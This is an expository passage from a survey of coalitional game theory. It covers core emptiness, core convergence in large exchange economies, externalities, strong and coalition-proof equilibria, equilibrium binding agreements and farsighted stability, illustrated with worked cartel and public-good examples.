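Knowing the grand coalition's worth does not always make it easy to tell whether the core is empty. In a graph game, each pair of players has a weight, and a coalition's worth is the sum of the weights between its members, so the grand coalition's worth is easy to compute. Yet *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (2008) establishes that deciding whether the core is non-empty is co-NP-complete for compact descriptions at least as expressive as graph games. A "no" answer can be checked quickly, because a set of at most n coalitions is enough to prove that the core is empty. For twenty players, that means finding at most twenty coalitions among about a million. If no weight is negative,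 the game is convex and has a non-empty core, so the hard cases are those in which some pairs have negative weights.

Without transferable utility, showing that an agreement survives requires finding an outcome and then establishing that no coalition can block it. *Non-Transferable Utility Coalitional Games via Mixed-Integer Linear Constraints* (2014) places this problem in the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ, which allows one search nested inside another.

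### Very many traders

Having many players makes the prediction simpler in one important kind of game, the exchange economy. People start with bundles of goods, and a coalition can redistribute whatever its members own. A competitive equilibrium consists of prices at which everyone buys the best bundle they can afford and demand equals supply.

Competitive outcomes are in the core if people always want more. If a coalition could make all its members better off, each member's new bundle would have to cost more than the goods that member started with, because otherwise the member would have bought it already. The coalition's new bundles would then cost more in total than its original goods, which is impossible because they are the same goods.

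A small economy's core usually contains other outcomes too. Suppose Ann has 3 apples and 1 loaf, Bob has 1 apple and 3 loaves, and each person's payoff is √(apples × loaves). At equal prices, they trade until each has 2 apples and 2 loaves, for a payoff of 2. Without trading, each would get √3, or about 1.73. The core therefore contains every efficient division that gives Ann a payoff between 1.73 and 2.27 and Bob the rest of the total payoff of 4.

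If we add an exact copy of each person and give each Ann 1.8 and each Bob 2.2, two Anns and one Bob receive 5.8 in total. Together they own 7 apples and 5 loaves, from which they can obtain √35, or about 5.92, so they block this division. The range of core payoffs shrinks as the number of copies rises.

| People of each type | Lowest core payoff for an Ann | Highest core payoff for an Ann |
|---|---|---|
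| 1 | 1.73 | 2.27 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 1.987 | 2.013 |
| 100 | 1.9987 | 2.0013 |

Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved the general result in 1963, and *Core of a replica economy* (Border, 2006) sets out a version of the proof. It first shows that people of the same type receive the same bundle in any core outcome. If they did not, the worst-treated person of each type could form a coalition that gives each member the average bundle for their type. It then shows that if no prices support an outcome, a coalition with the right mix of types can block it once the economy has enough people of each type. The competitive outcomes are therefore the only ones that stay in the core however large the economy becomes.

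Debreu and Scarf assumed that the number of types is fixed, that each trader starts with some of every good, and that preferences are strictly convex, meaning that traders prefer a mixture of two equally good bundles to either one. Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, objected that this approach needs many more traders of each type than there are types, which is far from economic reality. He instead modelled the traders as points on a line, so that no single trader has any influence. In this model the core and the set of competitive outcomes are exactly the same, even if all the traders differ and their preferences are not convex. The result still requires that traders want more of every good and that their preferences do not jump when a bundle changes slightly.

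Aumann noted that his theorem does not guarantee a core, since both sets may be empty, and that it does not apply where some traders, such as General Motors, are individually significant.

Schmeidler (1972), in *A Remark on the Core of an Atomless Economy*, proved that in an economy like Aumann's, any outcome that small coalitions cannot block is in the core, so blocking an outcome outside the core does not require a large share of the traders to coordinate. The apple and loaf economy behaves in a similar way. With 100 people of each type, four Anns and three Bobs can block an outcome that gives each Ann 1.95, and the same seven people could do so in an economy of millions. But "small" in Schmeidler's theorem refers to a share of the population, and even a tiny share of a continuum contains infinitely many traders.

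Blocking coalitions are also common. *On Blocking Coalitions* considers efficient outcomes that stay some distance from competitive ones as the economy grows. Among coalitions whose share of the population lies in any given range, the proportion that can block approaches one half. In the example, a large random coalition can block if it contains more people of the underpaid type, which happens about half the time.

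### Why the large-economy results fail with strong externalities

Traders who leave can exchange their own goods whatever everyone else does, and they care only about their own bundles. Externalities remove one or both of these conditions. Graziano, Pesce and Platino (2023), in *Decentralization in Non-Convex Economies with Externalities*, point out that a competitive outcome may be inefficient if people's consumption affects others. The grand coalition could then block it, so it would not be in the standard core. They recover an equivalence between core and equilibrium only by redefining both and allowing people to join coalitions part-time.

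The cartel shows how the reaction assumption continues to matter in a large group. Let 100 identical firms face the same demand as before. Under gamma, a firm that leaves the full cartel earns 0.014, against an equal share of 0.36, and no larger group gains by leaving either, so the monopoly price survives. Under delta, a lone firm earns 16 and the core is empty. Neither prediction approaches the competitive price of 2. (Customers are still not players in this model, so a firm cannot leave together with a group of buyers, as it could in an exchange economy.)

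Public goods cause a different problem. Muench and others found economies whose cores do not shrink to a Lindahl equilibrium, in which each person pays a personal price for the public good, as the number of players grows. Conley (1992), in *Convergence Theorems on the Core of a Public Goods Economy*, attributes this to increasing returns to coalition size. A blocking coalition in this literature enjoys only the public good it pays for itself, so a small coalition gives up most of the benefit when it leaves.

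In Ray's public-good model, if a departing coalition receives nothing from outsiders, a coalition of s people is worth (2/3) × s^(5/2), which makes the game convex. With three people, an equal share is 3.46, and core agreements can pay one person as little as 0.67 or as much as 6.62. With 100 people, an equal share is 667, and the range is 0.67 to 1,654. The core is therefore larger with 100 people, even relative to the equal share.

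Conley found two conditions, either of which can make the core shrink to the Lindahl outcomes. The first is that the value of multiplying the existing amount of the public good falls towards zero as that amount grows. For example, a television subscriber with a thousand channels would pay little for another thousand. The second is that the amount of private goods people would give up for a little more of the public good never approaches zero. This holds in Ray's model, but Conley notes that it does not ensure convergence when people's holdings of private goods can fall without limit, as transferable utility allows. Neither condition holds in most public-good economies. Allouch (2010), in *A core-equilibrium convergence in a public goods economy*, shows that when people also value the act of contributing, the core shrinks if each person eventually gains nothing more from what others provide.

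Externalities are less of a problem when no individual noticeably affects them, as with one driver's contribution to a city's traffic. Hammond (1998), in *On f-Core Equivalence with General Widespread Externalities*, partly extends the equivalence to this case, using a core in which only finite coalitions within a continuum of people can block an allocation. A finite coalition is too small to change total traffic, so its members can take it as given when they trade. This restriction also rules out any coalition large enough to reduce traffic.

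## Deciding how many players may deviate together

In the core, a coalition of any size can block an outcome. A modeller may want to limit this size, because three neighbours can agree on a plan more easily than three million strangers. The limit is easiest to set in a game with explicit strategies, because the modeller can then count the players who change strategy together.

### From one deviator to any number

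A choice of strategies is a k-strong equilibrium if no group of k or fewer players can all gain by changing their strategies together while everyone else's stay fixed. When k = 1 this is Nash equilibrium, and when k is the number of players it is strong Nash equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1959. Andelman, Feldman and Mansour point out in *Strong price of anarchy* (2009) that the levels are nested. Each increase in k adds deviations that an equilibrium must withstand, so the set of equilibria shrinks or stays the same.

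Group size is a crude measure of who can coordinate, since two firms in one town may collude more easily than two on different continents. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) cites a more flexible definition by Laraki, in which the modeller lists the coalitions that may deviate. This definition reduces to Nash equilibrium if the list contains only single players, and to strong Nash equilibrium if it contains every coalition.

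### The outsiders carry on as before

Strong equilibrium assumes that when a group deviates, the outsiders keep playing the strategies they had, and neither punish the deviators nor regroup. This reaction assumption differs from alpha, beta, gamma and delta.

In the three-firm market, this assumption reverses an earlier result. Suppose each firm produces 3 and earns 9, then two of them coordinate while the third keeps producing 3. The pair does best by producing (12 − 3)/2 = 4.5 in total, which earns 20.25, or about 10.1 each. When the third firm could respond to the merger, it expanded from 3 to 4 and each member of the pair earned 8. Merging is therefore profitable only if the third firm's output stays fixed. Every strong equilibrium must be a Nash equilibrium, and this market's only Nash equilibrium has each firm producing 3. Because two firms can gain by deviating from it together, the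 market has no strong equilibrium.

Holding the outsiders' strategies fixed makes sense when they cannot see the deviation or cannot respond in time. It makes less sense when a country publicly leaves a treaty, because the other members can reconsider their own commitments. In a repeated game, a strategy can include instructions to punish, so outsiders can punish a deviation severely without changing their strategies. This is how Aumann's strong equilibria of repeated games produce the beta core.

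### Five players and a shared benefit

Suppose each of five players may pay 1, and each payment gives every player, including the payer, 0.4. A payment therefore creates 2 in total but returns only 0.4 to the payer.

If nobody pays, everyone gets 0. If k players start paying while the others do not, each payer's payoff changes by 0.4k − 1.

| Players who start paying | Change for each payer | Change for each of the others |
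|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| 2 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| 3 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| 4 | +0.6 | +1.6 |
| 5 | +1.0 | none left |

When nobody pays, therefore, no single player or pair can gain by deviating, but three players can gain by deviating together. This outcome is a 2-strong equilibrium but not a 3-strong one.

If everybody pays, each player gets 5 × 0.4 − 1 = 1. A player who stops paying saves 1 and loses 0.4, a gain of 0.6, however many others pay. Likewise, a player who pays with probability p gains 0.6p by never paying. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore the outcome in which nobody pays. But three players who start paying together would each gain 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, so the game has no strong equilibrium.

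A modeller who allows pairs to deviate would predict that nobody contributes, while one who allows groups of three would have no prediction at all. (The three who start paying could each gain 0.6 by stopping again, which is the kind of weakness that coalition-proof equilibrium takes into account.)

The threshold also depends on what counts as a gain for the group. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, call an outcome k-resilient if no deviation by a group of up to k players makes even one member better off. By this stricter standard, the outcome in which nobody pays is not 2-resilient, because if one member of a pair pays, the other gains 0.4. Abraham and colleagues chose this standard to cover groups held together by threats or side payments, and groups that one player controls, for instance by hijacking other computers on a network.

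If players can make side payments but nobody can be forced, the natural test is whether a deviation raises the group's total payoff. When j members of a group of s start paying, that total changes by j × (0.4s − 1). This is positive only when the group has at least three members, so the threshold is again three.

### When a strong equilibrium exists

Nessah and Tian proved in 2014 that a strong equilibrium exists under three conditions. Each player's set of strategies must be closed, bounded and convex, where convex means that any mixture of two available strategies is also available. Payoffs must be continuous and concave. The third condition, coalition consistency, limits conflicts between the groups a player could join. It must be possible to give each coalition's members weights such that, whatever everyone is currently doing, one list of strategies suits every coalition. A list suits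 a coalition if the coalition's part of it maximises its members' weighted total payoff, given what the outsiders are currently doing.

The contribution game satisfies the first two conditions if players may pay any amount between 0 and 1, but it fails the third. Each player acting alone wants to pay 0, so the list would have to contain only zeros. But in the group of five, at least one member has at most a fifth of the total weight. Each unit that member pays costs the group at most 0.2 of the total weight and brings in 0.4, so the group wants that member to pay in full. The same conflict arises in groups of three because the smallest weight is at most a third. With equal weights, a pair prefers to pay nothing, so pairs don't create this conflict.

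Strong equilibria also exist in some congestion games, in which players choose resources such as roads and the payoff from each resource depends on how many others use it. Holzman and Law-Yone worked out which of these games have them. In a related setting, players assign jobs to machines, each job may take a different time on each machine, and each player wants the lowest possible load on their own machine. Andelman and colleagues proved that a strong equilibrium always exists in this setting.

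The assignment whose heaviest load is as small as possible, with ties broken by the second-heaviest load and so on, is a strong equilibrium. If a group could change machines so that all its members were better off, any machine that received a job would end with a load below what that job's owner faced before, and any machine that only lost jobs would have a lower load than before. Every affected machine would therefore end below the heaviest load that any member of the group had faced. The new assignment would then rank ahead of the one chosen as best, which is a contradiction. This result depends on excluding randomised moves. Andelman and colleagues found that with at least five identical machines and more than three identical jobs per machine, no strong equilibrium exists if players and groups may randomise.

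The core can also be used to show that a strong equilibrium exists. In *Stable Partitions in a Model with Group-Dependent Feasible Sets*, Le Breton and Weber (2003) study people who form groups by choosing the same option, such as a party platform. They assume that people never lose when someone joins their group and the group's option stays the same, and that other groups do not affect them. Under these assumptions, they prove that an outcome is a strong equilibrium exactly when its payoffs are in the core, defined to allow players to split into several groups. If the core is empty, there is no strong equilibrium, and Le Breton and Weber concede that few environments have a strong equilibrium.

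### Finding a strong equilibrium, or the nearest thing to one

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, review how hard it is to find a strong equilibrium. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete even for symmetric games with two players. For three players, it is as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The problem remains NP-complete in some network games even when only groups of a fixed size may deviate. Fast methods exist for certain congestion games and for coordination games on networks without loops.

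Liu and colleagues propose a substitute that always exists. It is the joint plan, possibly randomised, that minimises the largest average gain any coalition could get by deviating. In the contribution game, every player would pay with probability 5/8. A single player could then gain 0.6 × 5/8 = 0.375 by never paying, and all five could gain 3/8 = 0.375 each by always paying. Raising or lowering the probability would increase one of these gains. The result measures how unstable the game is, but it does not explain why players would follow a plan they could profitably abandon.

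Finding this plan is also NP-hard in general. Liu and colleagues give an algorithm that is fast when the network of players who jointly affect someone's payoff is close to a tree.

### Limiting the number of deviators

Computer scientists often fix k in advance, because they design systems for users who may collude but cannot all do so. Abraham and colleagues also argue that large coalitions are hard to form and coordinate.

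Abraham and colleagues' main example is a secret divided among n people so that nobody can reconstruct it without all n shares. If everyone is supposed to reveal their share at once, a person who stays silent learns the secret while the others do not. In their solution, a trusted mediator gives everyone new shares in each of a series of rounds. The shares belong to the real secret with probability α and to a dummy otherwise, and the players can tell whether the secret was real only after combining them. If anyone stays silent, the procedure stops for good.

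Suppose a player values everyone learning the secret at 1, nobody learning it at 0, and the best outcome of cheating at 3. Staying silent succeeds only in a real round, which occurs with probability α, so it is worth at most 3α. If α is no more than ⅓, a player gains nothing by staying silent. When α is exactly ⅓, the players need three rounds on average. The scheme withstands coalitions of up to n − 1 players, even by the strict standard that no member may gain. Abraham and colleagues also show how the players can carry out the mediator's calculations themselves.

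*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) examines how many players are needed to replace a mediator in other games. It allows up to k players to collude for gain and another t to behave in any way, perhaps because nobody knows what they want. The number needed depends on what the remaining players can use to protect themselves.

| What the players have | Condition on the number of players, n | Smallest n when k = 2 and t = 1 |
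|---|---|---|
| Private conversations only | n > 3k + 3t | 10 |
| Known payoffs and a way to punish deviators | n > 2k + 3t | 8 |
| Public announcements | n > 2k + 2t | 7 |
| Cryptography | n > k + 3t | 6 |
| Cryptography and a trusted registry of keys | n > k + t | 4 |

The last three rows allow a small error, so a deviator may still gain a negligible amount. Abraham and colleagues proved that below each threshold some games have equilibria that the players cannot reproduce without the mediator. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) extends the limit of k deviators to other equilibrium concepts, including some for games with sequential moves.

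Andelman and colleagues used the same limit to measure how much coordination helps. The price of anarchy is the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost, and the strong price of anarchy uses the worst strong equilibrium instead. Suppose job 1 takes 1 hour on machine A and 100 on machine B, and job 2 takes 100 on A and 1 on B. If each job is on its slow machine, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, because an owner who moved alone would share a machine and wait 101 hours instead of 100. It takes 100 times as long as necessary, but it is not a strong equilibrium, because both owners gain if they swap machines.

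Replacing 100 with a larger number makes the price of anarchy arbitrarily large. With m machines, however, the worst strong price of anarchy is between m and 2m − 1. If only groups of up to k of the n players can coordinate, the worst ratio is at least proportional to n/k and at most proportional to nm²/k. Allowing larger groups therefore improves the guarantee gradually.

In other games, allowing one more player to deviate can eliminate every stable outcome. Andelman and colleagues also studied players who build a network, where each player's cost is what they spend on links plus their distances to all other players. When a link costs between 1 and 2 units of distance, some network is always stable against deviations by pairs, but with six or more players, none is stable against deviations by groups of three. When a link costs 2 or more, strong equilibria exist and their total cost is at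 most twice the minimum. *On Strong Equilibria and Improvement Dynamics in Network Creation Games* (2017) showed that the worst-case total cost of a strong equilibrium is at least 1.5 times the minimum.

*Social Optimality Does Not Imply Coalitional Stability in Unweighted Max-k-Cut Games* (Gogoi, October 2026) shows that an outcome can withstand every small group of deviating players and still fail against a large one. The players can be thought of as radio operators choosing channels, each of whom wants as few interfering neighbours as possible on the same channel. Earlier researchers had proved that an assignment with the fewest possible clashes withstands any group of up to seven operators, and conjectured that it withstands groups of every size. The conjecture is true for two channels, but for three or more, Gogoi built a network in which sixteen operators can upset such an assignment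 by switching channels together.

Before they move, there are 16 clashes within the group and 8 between members and outsiders. Afterwards, there are none within the group and 24 with outsiders. The total stays at 24, but an internal clash hurts two members and an external clash hurts only one. The group therefore loses 32 less from internal clashes and 16 more from external ones. Each member gains 1, and the outsiders lose as much in total as the group gains. The two results leave open whether some group of 8 to 15 could do the same.

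### Several deviations at once

All these tests examine one deviating group at a time. In *Formation of coalition structures as a non-cooperative game 1*, Levando (2016) asks whether players may deviate from different coalitions simultaneously, in which direction, and whether deviators from different coalitions affect one another. He argues that cooperative game theory has no well-defined answers, and proposes a game in which all players choose a coalition structure at the same time. Existing concepts answer part of what he asks.

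The full cartel shows why simultaneous deviations matter. A firm that secretly produces 4 instead of its quota of 2 earns 16 rather than 12, provided the others comply. If two firms do this independently, total output is 10 and the price falls to 4, only 2 above the unit cost. Each then earns 4 × 2 = 8, less than it earned by complying. If the same two firms coordinate, each produces 2.5 and earns 12.5. Strong equilibrium covers the coordinated deviation, because it treats firms that move together as one group, but it does not cover the independent deviations, where each firm's calculation is correct only if the other keeps to its quota.

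Abraham, Dolev and Halpern come closer by distinguishing k players who seek a gain from t players who may do anything. In their (k, t)-robust equilibrium, the t unpredictable players cannot harm anyone else, and the k others cannot all gain by deviating, whatever the t players do. In the contribution game, the outcome in which nobody pays passes this test with k = 2 and t = 3. If three players paid unexpectedly, this would only help the other two, who would still lose 0.2 each by paying as well. But the test doesn't account for what the unpredictable players are likely to do, so it can show that an outcome is safe without predicting what would happen if several players deviated at once.

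Models differ in whether deviators may only break away into smaller groups or may also join players from other coalitions. In Ray and Vohra's negotiation rooms, they may only break away. Strong equilibrium allows both. Le Breton and Weber stress that the deviating group need not be an existing coalition, so it can draw members from several. In Abe's example with eight players, players 3 and 4 leave different coalitions to form a pair, which would be a single deviation by two players under strong equilibrium.

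When a group of players deviates, the rules of the game determine what happens to the partners they leave behind. Magaña and Carreras (2018) note in *Coalition formation and stability* that Hart and Kurz's gamma and delta versions of stability apply strong equilibrium to the game in which each player names a coalition. The players who do not deviate keep their choices fixed, but under the gamma rule their coalitions can still break up.

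Magaña and Carreras use the gamma rule and fix how a coalition shares its proceeds. Suppose a player alone gets 0, any pair gets 8, all three get 9, and symmetric players share equally. Each member of a pair then gets 4, more than the 3 each would get in the grand coalition, so players 1 and 2 can form a stable pair. If shares were negotiable, player 3 could break up the pair by offering player 1 a payoff of 5 and keeping 3. Fixed shares keep the pair stable by preventing player 3 from making that offer.

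In strong equilibrium, deviators in the same group affect one another because each one's payoff depends on the whole group's new strategies. But the modeller must also decide whether they can share information. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern give an example in which one player knows a number, either 0 or 1, that another would profit from guessing. An outcome in which nobody guesses withstands deviations by groups of three if the members can only agree on a plan in advance. It fails if they can also exchange messages after learning their private information. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* leaves information sharing among deviators as an open question for its own setting.

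A limit on deviators also differs from a limit on the size of the coalitions that may form, although Levando (2017), in *Formation of coalition structures as a non-cooperative game*, uses one number for both. For example, sixteen radio operators can change channels together and end up spread over three channels. *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes* (2025) restricts the size of coalitions but lets only one player move at a time. It finds that stability is guaranteed only if the one move allowed to a deviator is to leave a coalition that is above the minimum size. A modeller who caps coalitions at five members therefore still has to decide how many players may plan a deviation together.

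## Testing whether a threat to deviate is credible

A coalition that leaves an agreement may gain at first and lose once others respond. A modeller who uses the core checks whether any coalition could do better by leaving, but not whether a coalition could then do better by leaving the new outcome.

In the three-firm market with equal sharing, a firm that leaves the full cartel to earn 16 instead of 12 ends up with 9, because the other two firms then separate. In their handbook chapter, Ray and Vohra use this market to show that the core can exclude an agreement because of a gain that would not last.

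Without externalities, the inconsistency does not change the core. If a coalition blocks an agreement and a smaller group would then desert that coalition, the smaller group could have blocked the original agreement by itself. Repeating this argument with smaller and smaller groups eventually leads to one that nobody wants to leave, so every agreement outside the core faces at least one credible objection. With externalities, this argument fails because the smaller group's payoff also depends on what everyone else does.

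In *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, Ray and Vohra distinguish two ways a deviation can unravel. The departing group may break up further, or the players it left behind may reorganise, as the two remaining firms do here.

### When nobody can enforce a promise

Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, study players who can discuss their strategies freely but cannot commit to them, so any agreement has to be one they will want to keep. Nash equilibrium does not ensure this, because a group might still arrange a joint deviation. Strong Nash equilibrium is too strict, because an agreement can fail its test due to a deviation that the group's own members would abandon.

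Coalition-proof Nash equilibrium counts only the deviations that would hold together. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, set out the definition in steps:

1. Any deviation by a single player is self-enforcing.
2. A deviation by a larger group is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it has a further self-enforcing deviation that makes all the smaller group's members better off.
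3. A choice of strategies is coalition-proof if no group of any size has a self-enforcing deviation that makes all its members better off.

The definition is recursive, so to judge a deviation by three players, the modeller must first judge the deviations open to each pair and each individual among them. Everyone outside the group of three keeps their strategy fixed throughout.

In the five-player contribution game, three players can each gain 0.2 by starting to pay together. But any one of them can then raise their own payoff from 0.2 to 0.8 by stopping, so the deviation is not self-enforcing. Deviations by four or five players fail for the same reason, and smaller groups gain nothing by paying. The outcome in which nobody pays is therefore coalition-proof, although the game has no strong equilibrium.

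Moreno and Wooders prove more generally that if repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies leaves only one outcome, that outcome is coalition-proof. A strategy is strictly dominated if another strategy gives the player more whatever the others do. In the contribution game, one round of deletion is enough, because each player always does better by not paying.

Three competing firms that each produce 3 are also in a coalition-proof equilibrium. If the third kept its output at 3, two of them could agree to produce 2.25 each and earn about 10.1 each instead of 9. But either could then raise its output to 3.375 and earn about 11.4.

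Some games have no coalition-proof Nash equilibrium. In Moreno and Wooders's example, three players each choose heads or tails. If all three choices match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each from player 3. Otherwise player 3 wins a penny from each of them. The game has three Nash equilibria. In the first, players 1 and 2 choose heads and player 3 chooses tails, but players 1 and 2 can switch to tails together and win a penny each, the most they can win. The second swaps heads and tails, and fails for the same reason. In the third, all three players toss separate coins, and players 1 and 2 lose half a penny each on average. They can break even by both choosing heads, and neither can then do better by deviating alone.

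Moreno and Wooders solve this problem by letting players coordinate their random choices. Suppose players 1 and 2 follow the same coin toss, which player 3 cannot see, and player 3 tosses a separate coin. Everyone then breaks even on average, and no group can improve on the arrangement. Coordination can also remove an equilibrium, because it gives deviating groups more options.

### When agreements bind the players who sign them

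A modeller who assumes binding agreements needs a different test. In a market with only two firms, each firm produces 3 and earns 18 if they form a cartel. A firm that secretly produced 4.5 would earn 20.25, so the cartel is not a Nash equilibrium and therefore not coalition-proof. If the agreement is binding, however, a firm's only alternative is to refuse to sign. The two would then compete and earn 16 each, so both prefer to sign.

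Ray and Vohra draw the same contrast using the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both gain from cooperating, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is the only coalition-proof equilibrium, while mutual cooperation is the only binding agreement the two can reach together.

Their equilibrium binding agreements are also defined recursively, starting with every player alone. Nobody can split further, so any Nash equilibrium between single players counts as stable. The modeller then works up through coarser coalition structures, which have larger coalitions. A group blocks an outcome if it can lead a move to a finer structure that has already passed the test and makes all the group's members better off.

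The leading group may need other groups to break away as well. Ray and Vohra therefore require that if any of these other groups stayed where they were, the resulting structure would be unstable, and one of them would want to lead the rest of the move. They predict the coarsest structure that survives, because negotiations begin with everyone in a single group.

If one of three firms leaves the full cartel, the other two would split up, so the firm that leaves can expect only 9. The cartel with equal shares therefore survives.

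With five firms and the same costs and demand, the answer changes.

| Coalition structure | Profit of each firm | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| All five alone | 4 | Yes |
| One pair, three alone | 2.88 in the pair, 5.76 alone | No: a pair member gets 4 once all are alone |
| Three together, two alone | 3 in the trio, 9 alone | No: a trio member gets 4 once all are alone |
| Two pairs, one alone | 4.5 in a pair, 9 alone | Yes |
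| Four together, one alone | 4 in the four, 16 alone | No: two pairs get 4.5 each |
| Three together, one pair | 5.33 in the trio, 8 in the pair | No: a firm leaving the trio gets 9 |
| All five together | 7.2 | No: a lone firm gets 9 |

The structure with two pairs is stable because if one pair split, the other would too. A firm that left its partner would earn 5.76 if the other pair stayed together, but once that pair split, every firm would earn 4, less than the 4.5 the firm started with. Because the two pairs hold together, a firm that leaves the full cartel can count on earning 9. The five firms end up with a total profit of 27, even though they could have signed a binding agreement to share 36.

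Ray and Vohra computed the stable structures for up to nine firms. The full cartel fails with five, six, seven or eight firms and survives in the other cases. They explain that a large cartel is safe when the structures that might follow its breakup are unstable. Adding a firm can create a stable intermediate structure, which makes leaving attractive, and adding more firms can remove that stability.

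### Looking past the next move

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable sets were an early attempt to count only credible objections. A set of outcomes is stable if no coalition can use one outcome in the set to upset another, and every outcome outside the set can be upset by some coalition using an outcome inside it.

The majority game has an empty core but has stable sets. One consists of the three divisions that give two players half each and the third nothing. Moving from one of these divisions to another benefits only one player, who cannot make the change alone. In any other division, at least two players get less than half, and together they can switch to a division that gives them half each.

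A coalition may still object to an outcome in a stable set. The usual defence is that the objection leads to an outcome outside the set, which another coalition will then overturn, so the gain will not last. John Harsanyi pointed out in 1974 that the objecting coalition might welcome this second change, and might even have objected in order to provoke it.

Ray and Vohra illustrate the criticism with an example by Licun Xue. Two players are in state a, where each gets 1. Player 1 can move them to state b, where each gets 0, and player 2 can then move them to state c, where each gets 10. The only stable set contains a and c, because player 1 loses by moving from a to b. Yet player 1 should clearly move to b, since player 2 will then move them to c.

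Harsanyi's remedy leads to the farsighted objection, a chain of moves from one outcome to another in which every coalition that moves prefers the final outcome to the one it moves away from, whatever it receives in between. A farsighted stable set meets the same two conditions as an ordinary stable set, with farsighted objections in place of single-step ones. In Xue's example, this set contains only c.

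Looking ahead can also protect an agreement. Ray and Vohra adapt a model of political power by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, in which three players have power 4, 5 and 6. A group of current rulers can take over if it has more than half of the rulers' total power. The rulers divide a prize of 1 in proportion to their power, and everyone else gets nothing.

| Rulers | Payoff to the player with power 4 | Payoff to the player with power 5 | Payoff to the player with power 6 |
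|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 5 and 6 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Any two players have more than half of the total power of 15, and both would gain by expelling the third, so rule by all three is not in the core. But the stronger member of any pair would then have more than half of the remaining power and could expel the weaker one. The weaker member would end up with nothing, so no pair forms and all three continue to rule.

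This reasoning works only if the weaker member cares enough about the future. If the prize is awarded every period and a pair would rule for one period before breaking up, the player with power 4 chooses between 0.44 once and 0.27 in every period. That player refuses to join player 5 if a payoff next period is worth more than 40% of the same payoff now. In the other two pairs, the weaker member refuses at even lower percentages.

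The result also depends on each pair having a stronger member. If the weakest player's power rose from 4 to 5, the two players with power 5 could expel the player with power 6, who would get nothing. Neither could then expel the other, and each would get half.

Farsighted players can also reach a different result if they are free to merge again. Chander proves that equal shares form a farsighted stable set in a class of symmetric games that includes the firms' market. With five firms, a firm that left the full cartel could earn 9 while the other four were in two pairs. But members of those pairs could leave too, accepting 4 each for a time, because all five firms would then gain by forming the cartel again and earning 7.2 each, which is what the first firm earned before it left. The cartel failed under equilibrium binding agreements because firms that separated could not merge again.

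When coalitions are farsighted, it is also important to specify what they can impose on others. Von Neumann and Morgenstern let a coalition that changes an outcome choose everyone's new payoff, provided it can obtain its own members' share. This makes no difference when the modeller looks only one move ahead, but *The Farsighted Stable Set* (Ray and Vohra, 2013) shows that it matters when further moves follow.

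They give an example in their handbook chapter. Players 1, 2 and 3 can obtain 6 together, any two of them can obtain 2, and a player alone gets nothing. Player 4 adds nothing to any coalition. Suppose the initial division is 2, 2, 2, 0. Player 4 changes it to 6, 0, 0, 0, player 2 then changes it to 0, 0, 0, 6, and players 1 and 2 finally change it to 1, 1, 0, 4. Each player who moves ends up with more than they had when they moved, so the chain is a valid farsighted objection, and the final division is a farsighted stable set by itself. Player 4 gets 4 although they contribute nothing, because the definition lets one player rearrange the payoffs of others.

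Ray and Vohra respond by requiring a coalition to respect what the players outside it can obtain and decide for themselves. This change reverses the theory's relation to the core. In a superadditive game with transferable utility, any agreement that gives every smaller coalition strictly more than its worth is by itself a farsighted stable set under their definition. Under the earlier definition, no such agreement can belong to any farsighted stable set, provided that some smaller coalition has a positive worth when a player alone gets nothing.

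### Forecasts that are too hopeful or too cautious

A farsighted objection requires only one chain of moves that ends well. The coalition that makes the first move therefore forecasts optimistically, because other chains might begin with the same move and end badly.

Chwe, in *Farsighted Coalitional Stability*, proposed a cautious alternative, the largest consistent set, for coalitions that form freely and act in public but cannot make binding contracts. An outcome belongs to the set if every move away from it might lead to an outcome in the set that leaves some member of the moving coalition no better off. That outcome may be the immediate result of the move or the end of a farsighted chain that follows it. One such possibility deters the move, however unlikely it is. The set is the largest one in which every move away from an outcome is deterred in this way.

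Ray and Vohra extend Xue's example to show how each forecast can fail. Player 1 can again move from a, where both get 1, to b, where both get 0. Player 2 can now move from b to either c or d.

| | Payoffs in c | Payoffs in d | What player 2 would choose | What player 1 should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 10, 10 | 0, 20 | d | Stay at a |
| Second version | 10, 20 | 0, 10 | c | Move to b |

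In both versions, the farsighted stable set contains c and d, and the largest consistent set contains a, c and d. The optimistic forecast is wrong in the first version because it has player 1 leave a in the hope of reaching c. The cautious forecast is wrong in the second because it has player 1 stay at a for fear of d, which player 2 would never choose. Neither method takes into account that player 2 will pick whichever of c and d is better for player 2.

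Xue suggested testing whole paths of moves for stability instead of single outcomes, which gives the right answer in both versions. Ray and Vohra then add a third player and a state where players 2 and 3 each want to move somewhere different. Each player's preferred path upsets the other's, so Xue's method finds no stable path from that state and leaves out moves to it. Yet both players would do better by going there, whichever of them moved first. Ray and Vohra therefore specify a protocol, the rules that determine who moves when.

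In some games, assuming optimism or caution leads to the same prediction. Kimya (2023) identifies two conditions under which the farsighted stable set is unique and equals the largest consistent set. One condition rules out infinite chains of moves.

The largest consistent set often exists when other solutions do not. Béal, Durieu and Solal (2007), in *Farsighted Coalitional Stability in TU-Games*, prove that it is non-empty in every game with transferable utility, including games with an empty core. But existence is a weak reason to use a test that can retain an outcome because of a mistake no sensible player would make.

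### Outsiders who lure members away

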